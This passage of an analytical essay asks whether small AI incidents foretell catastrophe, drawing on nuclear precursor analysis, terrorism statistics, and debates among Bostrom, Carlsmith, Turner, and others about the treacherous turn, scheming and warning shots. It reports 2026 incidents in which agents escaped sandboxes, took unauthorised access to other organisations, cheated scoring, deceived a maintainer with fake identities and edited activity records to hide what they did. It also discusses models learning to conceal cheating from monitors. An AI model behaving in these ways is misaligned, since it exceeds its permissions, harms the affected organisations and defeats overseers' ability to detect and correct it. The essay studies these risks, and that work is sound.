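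If the scores are right, their sum should be roughly the expected number of accidents. The scores for the significant precursors on the NRC's list from June 1973 until the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 add up to about 0.9, and there was one accident. This is a weak test because one accident would also fit a sum several times higher or lower, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for more than three quarters of the total, and the analysts calculated the scores after the accident.

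A raw count of precursors reveals little about their risk. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so their average risk was about 67 times that of the other 72. Both were losses of outside power, one of the most frequent types of event to start a precursor. In this case a common cause was also the dangerous one, but the analysts needed the model to know that.

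The method can only find accident paths that someone has put in the model. A fire has the highest score on the NRC's list, yet in 2024 most of the agency's plant models still did not include fires inside the plant. Analysts have to judge those risks separately, with less precise methods.

### Which AI harms meet the condition

Small events can predict large ones if the same mechanism produces both, or if someone can model the path from one to the other. Injury rates at Texas City met neither condition. Terrorist attacks seem to meet the first, and nuclear near misses meet the second. AI harms also differ in which condition they meet, if either.

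**Fraud and biological attack.** A scam call cannot lead to a pandemic through any sequence of further failures, so fraud meets neither condition. A fall in fraud would be no more reassuring about pathogens than BP's injury rates were about explosions. More relevant small events would be people asking a model for help with a pathogen, getting round its filters, or trying to order dangerous DNA from a supplier that refuses.

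The record of terrorism is more relevant, since it concerns people who want to kill. A power law fitted to the death tolls of past attacks implies about a 1 in 5 million chance, over 40 years, of an attack that kills 80 million people, about 29,000 times as many as died in the September 11 attack on New York. But that estimate is meaningless for a pandemic, because the power law describes attacks with bombs, guns and fires, which do not spread from victim to victim. If AI systems make pathogens easier to produce, they change the mix of weapons that the power law depends on.

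Chatbot errors and AI-caused infrastructure failures partly share a cause, because a language model can be equally unreliable when it answers a question and when it controls a server. But an error in a conversation usually reaches one user, who may notice it, whereas an error in a system that runs a power grid can spread before anybody reacts. A company whose chatbot makes fewer errors every year could still be giving a coding agent more and more power over critical systems.

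Faulty changes that a test catches before release, and outages such as the 13-hour one an agent caused at Amazon, are better precursors than wrong answers. Engineers could probably adapt the nuclear method, since they can list the parts of a computer network and measure how often each fails. They would have to allow for backups that can fail together because they rely on the same model. The NRC faces a simpler version of this problem when a single cause disables several safety devices.

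The small and large events look most alike when the small one is an agent exceeding its limits and the large one is loss of control. An agent that ignores a restriction in order to finish a task and one that ignores its operators in order to keep control are both acting against limits that people set. Mitchell and Hobbhahn disagree about whether the cause is the same. But analysts could also try to model the path from the small event to the large one without settling that dispute, by asking what else would have had to go wrong.

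The attack on Hugging Face could have become a lasting loss of control only if the agents had a reason to keep control, could go on running on computers outside OpenAI's reach, and could survive the effort to stop them. If the probabilities of these were 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the attack would score 1 in 100,000. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the score could be anything from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100. Operators test backup generators every month and know roughly how often they fail, but nobody has comparable figures for how often an agent would have a reason to keep control.

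Controlled tests can supply a few of the numbers, such as how often agents exceed the scope of a task. Even a crude score could also help rank incidents. Many more things would have had to go wrong for the agent that took a stranger's place in a gym class to cause a catastrophe than for the agents that took administrator control of a research cluster. The monthly counts of loss-of-control incidents do not reflect this difference.

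A precursor analysis also needs a detailed account of each event. The NRC gets one because operators have to report events and it can send inspectors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that AI agents' memory systems may not record enough for investigators to trace what happened.

### Hazards that change

The greatest weakness of all these comparisons is that an AI system's abilities grow. A refinery does not gain new abilities between inspections, and a reactor designed in the 1970s can still have roughly the same accidents it could have then. Hunter reports that the 2015–2024 data revealed no new ways for components to fail. In AI, agents that could break into companies on their own appeared within a few years of the first popular chatbots. A model of how AI accidents happen would need new branches for each generation of systems, and the most important branch might be one that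 no earlier system could have taken.

Terrorism falls somewhere in between, since terrorists learn and find new weapons. Even so, the share of deadly attacks that killed at least 10 people stayed at around 8% between 1999 and 2006, while the number of deadly attacks a year rose about 20-fold, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard say that such stability is unlikely to last in the long term, partly because technology changes. For AI, nobody has yet shown a stable pattern of severity that could be extrapolated.

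AI systems may also adapt to the people who watch them. A model may behave better if it recognises a test, whereas a backup generator does not start more reliably because an inspector is present. Terrorists also respond to the police, but AI developers train the systems they monitor, and penalising visible cheating can teach a model to hide it. A fall in detected cases could therefore mean less misbehaviour or better concealment, while the fall in BP's injury rate reflected a real drop in injuries.

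## Whether a misaligned system would show itself early

A fall in reported misbehaviour could mean that AI systems are becoming safer or that they are learning to hide what they do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why a system might hide its aims. If its goals conflict with its developers' and it can recognise that they could retrain it or switch it off, it does best by cooperating for as long as they can stop it, and acting on its own goals only afterwards. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn. If the most dangerous systems behave this way, people will see good behaviour until it is too late to respond.

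The argument depends on four assumptions about the system:

- It has a goal that extends beyond its current task, so it gains something by waiting.
- It understands that people are watching and would correct it.
- It can judge whether an attempt to get round them would succeed.
- It can keep behaving well for as long as necessary, including in tests.

A system without a long-term goal has no reason to wait, and a system without the other three would probably give itself away.

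Bostrom also described how a good safety record could mislead people. In his story, driverless vehicles and other machines have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter systems are safer, and they trust the smartest one because of a trend that had nothing to do with its aims. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) refers to this story in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* when he warns that people may blame early misbehaviour on a lack of intelligence when the cause was misalignment.

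A system can hide its behaviour without being intelligent. Carlsmith quotes an account of an experiment by Ofria with simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated inside a computer. To stop them from copying themselves faster, Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. When he randomised the test's inputs so that they could not recognise it, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed. This happened without any planning by the organisms, because Ofria's rule deleted those that were fast in the test and spared those that were fast only outside it. Developers who train away every bad act they can see might accidentally get a similar result.

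A misaligned system could also behave well without hiding anything, because it has never had the option that would reveal the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasize this possibility in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to a critical review, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, they argue that nobody can train a system on choices that only a far more powerful system would have. A chatbot, for instance, cannot replace people with puppets that praise it. They compare this to contraception, a new option that let people avoid the reproduction for which evolution had selected them. The review replies that most people still want children, so what evolution instilled has survived the change fairly well.

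### Warning shots

Carlsmith expects some misaligned systems to misbehave visibly before they are dangerous. Weaker systems are easier to correct, and they are more likely to be caught misbehaving because they are worse at predicting when people will notice. His 2021 list of possible warning shots included lying to people, breaking out of contained environments, gaining unauthorised access to resources and manipulating the signals that reward a system during training. He wrote that such behaviour in early agents should make people "sit up straight" and would be important evidence that training methods were failing.

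How many warnings people get depends on the order in which abilities arrive. To give a warning, a system must understand that power would be useful to it, but not yet understand that grabbing it now would fail. Carlsmith points out that these two kinds of understanding may be closely related, so the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never happen, even if AI improves gradually. If a developer released a model every two months, about six models might misbehave openly if the two were a year apart, but there might be none if they were a month apart.

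The most worrying behaviour, acting well in training while planning to seize power afterwards, cannot appear early because it requires a system to have a model of itself, the people training it, and the difference between training and use. The lack of long-term deception by chatbots around 2020 is therefore almost no evidence about whether later systems would deceive. Carlsmith does not count the false statements of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as a warning shot. He does expect cruder systems to show cruder versions of deception, like the lies that children tell and adults easily spot.

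The researcher Ben Garfinkel was more hopeful in 2020, in remarks that Carlsmith quotes. He argued that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same way. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Developers can find and fix problems during that stage. In their view, OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

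Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this being true. Their history is fair, but patches work best on faults that users can see, and a patch can make concealment worse. Carlsmith notes that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Something similar has since happened with models penalised for reasoning openly about cheating.

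Carlsmith gives three reasons for not relying on warnings. People may recognise a problem and still not solve it. Some developers may continue anyway because they see less risk or care more about profit or keeping up with a rival. More capable systems should also give fewer warnings, even if nobody has fixed the problem, because they can better predict what people will notice. He acknowledges that people may also get better at detecting misbehaviour, so the number of warnings depends on which ability improves faster.

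### Whether good behaviour counts as evidence

Someone who expects a treacherous turn can explain a system's good behaviour as easily as its bad behaviour. Barnett and colleagues object that this makes the theory useless. They agree that demanding an actual hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they think a theory about current training methods should make testable predictions about current systems. They call a theory that applies only to future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable", and compare it to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Harmless cookies so far would not rule that out, but they think nobody should take the idea seriously without specific evidence.

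The analogy works because people have met many co-workers, and almost none were poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent systems. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a reason to discount a chatbot's friendliness, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it acted friendly, and a co-worker has had no such training.

This justifies giving good behaviour less weight, but not none. Millions of people use AI systems every day, and Barnett and colleagues note that users rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. If a plotting system revealed itself in 1 conversation in a million, the chance of 10 million conversations without a slip would be about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record would nearly rule such a system out. A more careful system that slipped once in a billion conversations would have a 99% chance of producing the same record, which would therefore be almost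 no evidence against it. Everyday use is also weak evidence against a system that would turn on people only when given a real chance of success, which an ordinary conversation does not offer.

So it matters how likely training is to produce careful plotters, or schemers, in the first place. One argument that it is likely, from a later report by Carlsmith, is that more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, since scoring well helps it get released. A system that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

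Alex Turner, an AI researcher, rejects this counting argument in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. Among possible neural networks, far more memorise their training examples and fail on everything else than learn a general rule. By the counting argument, a network trained on some addition problems should therefore fail on new ones, yet such networks often get new ones right. Counting the possible networks does not show which of them training will produce. Turner concludes that the counting argument provides roughly no evidence, and that without it scheming looks much less likely. Developers could then rely more on trying things and seeing what happens.

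Turner limits this conclusion to language models that have had only light further training, and does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. The agents of 2026 resemble those systems more closely than they resemble lightly trained language models. When a commenter asked Turner about training capable systems for a very long time on tasks that reward results, he agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because people who train for agency may well get it. He also worries about companies or individuals giving agents large projects, and about governments misusing AI.

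*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* finds more positive evidence in good behaviour. Models trained to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, have also followed instructions about programming or in other languages. The review suggests this might extend to situations where a system has far more power. If it does, people could use a trustworthy system to build a slightly more capable one, and so on, without ever having to control something vastly smarter than its overseers.

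A commenter on the review objected that this assumes a trustworthy system at the start. Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour, and cheating in a program is much easier to detect than a flaw in an argument that some new system is safe. The commenter also recalled an early experiment in which people rated how well a simulated robot hand held a ball. The hand learned to look as if it was holding the ball, because that was easier and the raters couldn't tell the difference. Apparent good behaviour is weaker evidence when people can't verify it, and the work that matters most for safety is among the hardest to verify.

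The charge of untestability also applies to the theory that AI systems have human drives. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of these things, so they fit a theory of human drives better. But humans have done almost every kind of bad thing, including trying to take over the world. If any harmful act can count as human, the theory of human drives is no easier to refute than the theory of alien ones, and it would not be very reassuring if true.

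Researchers can partly test the theory of the treacherous turn before any turn happens, because they can study the mechanisms it relies on in weaker systems. They can test whether models behave differently when they think someone is watching, whether punishing visible faults produces hidden ones, and whether models reason about their own release. Negative results in increasingly capable systems should lower confidence in the theory. But these experiments can't establish how a system would behave with a real chance of taking control. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* concludes that the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are consistent with any probability of a takeover from 10% to 90%.

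### Warnings that have not come true yet

People have warned about dangerous AI for years, while each new model turned out not to be catastrophic. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that this does little to discredit them. He describes a doctor whose patient is trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. If something will happen eventually, a warning that it might happen now is not a failed prediction just because it doesn't happen this time. Alexander applies this to people who worried about AI systems trained with 10^23 calculations, then 10^24, then 10^25.

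Suppose the doctor thinks each of the four doses has a 20% chance of being the lowest lethal dose, and that there is a 20% chance all four are safe.

| Next dose | Chance that this dose kills | Chance that any dose up to 1,000 mg kills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 20% | 80% |
| 250 mg | 25% | 75% |
| 500 mg | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 mg | 50% | 50% |

Each safe dose is evidence that the drug is harmless, so the last column falls. But the remaining risk is concentrated in fewer doses, which makes the next one more dangerous. The patient is right that the doctor should worry less about the drug overall, but wrong to conclude that 1,000 mg is safer than 100 mg was.

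The argument depends on having good reason to believe in a lethal dose. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, asked when someone who wrongly believes that something is inevitable should give up that belief. Another commenter gave the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks every day is equally likely. After one quiet day, they should barely change their estimate. After 990 quiet days, they should be at about 50%, because they originally gave about a 1% chance to the event happening in the last ten days and a 1% chance to it not happening within the 1,000 days at all.

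A reply that appears to be by Alexander uses the example of the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. Living to 110 would hardly have suggested that Castro was immortal, since a few people live that long, but at 150 it would have been time to consider the possibility. Commenters pointed out that life expectancy tables make this judgement easy for people, whereas for AI it is not clear what to count as age. It could be years, the computing power used in training, or the amount of training data, and the same safe record covers a different share of the expected danger on each scale. Alexander's argument cannot be used for or against someone who predicts a catastrophe without saying by what point they would have expected it.

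Someone of Castro's age who had just had a clean cancer scan was much less likely to die in the next month than the average person that age, because most deaths in old age follow months of visible decline. A lack of symptoms is similarly reassuring about AI harms that build up gradually, such as a flaw that makes agents a little more reckless with each generation. It isn't reassuring about a treacherous turn, because we would expect no symptoms before one.

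### What a clean record and an incident must count for

A person's beliefs have to fit together whichever way the evidence turns out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that misalignment is the main source of catastrophic risk. Take the same made-up chances as before for a clean record, meaning one with no clear case of misalignment: 95% if something else is the main source, and 80% if misalignment is but tends to stay out of sight. After a clean record, the person should believe that misalignment is the main source with probability

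0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 36%

The clean record has barely mattered. But a clean record with a chance of 80% leaves a 20% chance of a clear incident, against 5% if something else is the main source. If an incident happens, the figure should be

0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 73%

The table gives the results for other beliefs about how well misalignment would stay hidden.

| Chance of a clean record if misalignment is the main source | After a clean record | After a clear incident |
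|---|---|---|
| 99% | 41% | 12% |
| 95% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 36% | 73% |
| 30% | 17% | 90% |

Someone who discounts a clean record because they expected it anyway is in one of the upper rows, and must also accept what that row implies about an incident. If a clean record doesn't change their view, an incident shouldn't either. If they are so sure of concealment that a clean record slightly confirms their view, a clumsy, visible incident should count heavily against it. Someone in the 80% row can learn little from a clean record and a lot from an incident, but only because they gave an incident an 11% chance.

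In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accuses people who worry about alignment of trying "to have the evidence both ways". He says they treated the bizarre conduct of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but did not treat the scarcity of similar cases as evidence that it is easy. He accepts that someone could consistently learn nothing from either and mention Sydney only to illustrate a view they already held. Yudkowsky and Soares might take this position, since they think a system's conduct while weak reveals little about what it would do when strong. But then their list of misbehaving chatbots can't be evidence for their theory. In the same essay, Carlsmith announced that he was about to join Anthropic, whose business would benefit if alignment proved manageable, but he also wrote that relying on the good conduct of AI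 systems smarter than people "seems extremely dangerous".

The same rule applies to future evidence. In an essay on predictable updating from about the time of GPT-4, Carlsmith explains that people can often predict which way their estimate will move, but the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, must equal their current estimate. In the 80% row, there is an 89% chance of moving down to 36% and an 11% chance of moving up to 73%, and the weighted average is 40%. So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate of a risk will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

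Carlsmith thinks people often treat a future danger as abstract and then react strongly to something they had already expected. He uses his own mistake as an example. In 2021 he put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of system by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems arrived. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than that when he faced one, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

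Becoming more worried over time can be reasonable. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of killing the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate should then rise to 10%. It should not rise to 50%, because they have learned nothing about the size of the waterfall. Someone who had long expected capable AI agents could similarly have become a little more worried as they arrived, without learning anything new about whether the agents were misaligned.

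Suppose that in late 2025 someone thought there was a 20% chance that misalignment was the main source of catastrophic risk, and a 60% chance that AI agents would break into a real company within a year. If a break-in would have raised their 20% to 50%, their estimates were inconsistent, because the break-in scenario alone contributes 60% of 50%, or 30%, which is more than their total of 20%. They should have started at 30% or more, or expected a break-in to raise their estimate by less.

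### What the events of 2026 imply

Carlsmith's 2021 list of warning shots fits the agents' conduct best of the earlier predictions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped a contained environment, gained unauthorised access and tried to cheat the scoring, and an agent in AISI's security test used fake identities to deceive a software maintainer. But Carlsmith had in mind systems that seek power because it serves their objectives, whereas these agents took credentials and control of computers mainly to pass a test that people had set them.

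Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares were also partly right. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, and named flattery and reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face was reward hacking on a much larger scale. Barnett and colleagues also claimed that developers would see such problems in time and correct them, which has proved only partly true. OpenAI missed the warning signs in May. It later made the kind of correction Garfinkel expected by pausing training, but only after agents had broken into other organisations.

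OpenAI's explanation of the attack also resembles Turner's explanation of a well-known program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive in circles and collect points instead of finishing the race. Turner says this happened because the training directly rewarded driving in circles, and that people should not use it as a model for an AI that decides for itself to pursue its reward. OpenAI linked the attack to a training run that had reinforced similar behaviour. Unlike the boat program, however, the Hugging Face agents reasoned about what their judges would check, and some thought about how to conceal what they were doing.

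The evidence gives less support to the theory of alien drives. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that AI systems had so far misbehaved mostly for goals that people could recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful, and that he had seen no especially worrying case of one going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. The 2026 cases mostly fit that description. The closest to an exception is the agent that prepared to copy outgoing emails. Nobody had given it that goal, but it was probably confused about its task.

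These agents did not fit a strict version of the treacherous turn, in which misaligned systems always wait until they can win. They acted despite having almost no chance of keeping what they took. Either they had no long-term aim to protect, or they could not predict that people would catch them. Their concealment was also mostly local, such as editing a record of earlier activity when somebody became suspicious. This is some evidence about the present generation of systems, which seem ready to cross a limit when a task is hard and a workaround is available. It is much weaker evidence that no system was waiting, because a system that hid successfully would not be among the known cases.

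How far the incidents should move someone towards seeing misalignment as the main source depends mostly on how likely the incidents were anyway. Suppose someone starts with a 60% chance that the main source is something else, 20% that it is misalignment with early signs, and 20% that it is misalignment that stays hidden. Suppose also that misalignment with early signs gave a 70% chance of clear incidents by the end of 2026. The other two possibilities might each have given a 5% chance, or a 50% chance if careless testing makes such incidents common whatever the main danger is.

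| Main source of catastrophic risk | Before | After, if incidents had a 5% chance otherwise | After, if they had a 50% chance otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something else | 60% | 17% | 56% |
| Misalignment with early signs | 20% | 78% | 26% |
| Misalignment that stays hidden | 20% | 6% | 19% |

Mitchell, who blames the incidents mainly on human decisions, would presumably favour a figure near 50%. Hobbhahn, who thinks the behaviour is hard to train away, might favour a lower one. The higher figure seems closer to what informed people should have believed in late 2025, because reward hacking was already familiar and developers were giving agents more access and harder tasks. But some agents misbehaved when nobody had asked them to hack anything, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal, and this is a reason to go somewhat below 50%. At 50%, a clean record in 2026 would have been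 weak evidence for misuse, lowering the total for misalignment only from 40% to 35%.

In both cases, visible incidents are evidence for misalignment that shows early signs over misalignment that stays hidden. This is mildly encouraging, because early signs give people a chance to respond. But the two kinds can be stages of one process, in which systems misbehave openly until they are capable enough to hide it. Carlsmith describes this process in arguing that warnings become rarer as systems become more capable. Anyone who takes this argument seriously should leave some probability in the table's last row rather than move it all to the row above.

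The incidents are also evidence about misuse, because agents that can break into a company when nobody asked them to can do it when a criminal does ask. Suppose someone had put the risk of catastrophe at 3% from misuse and 2% from misalignment, so that misalignment made up 40% of the total. If the events of 2026 raise those figures to 4.5% and 4%, the total rises from 5% to 8.5%, but misalignment's share rises only to 47%. So the attack on Hugging Face could be very bad news and still be only weak evidence about which source is likelier to cause a catastrophe.

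For more capable systems, improvements such as the fall in sandbox escapes among Anthropic's recent models will be the hardest evidence to interpret. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to make fewer visible mistakes as they get better at predicting consequences, so he would expect a falling rate from both misaligned and safe systems.

Evidence that a model cannot anticipate would help tell the two apart. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing old records. If developers regularly reviewed old records with better tools than they had when the records were made, they could count the misaligned acts that their live monitoring missed. A fall in missed acts would be better evidence of safety than a fall in alarms, though a system able to tamper with its own records could defeat this check too.
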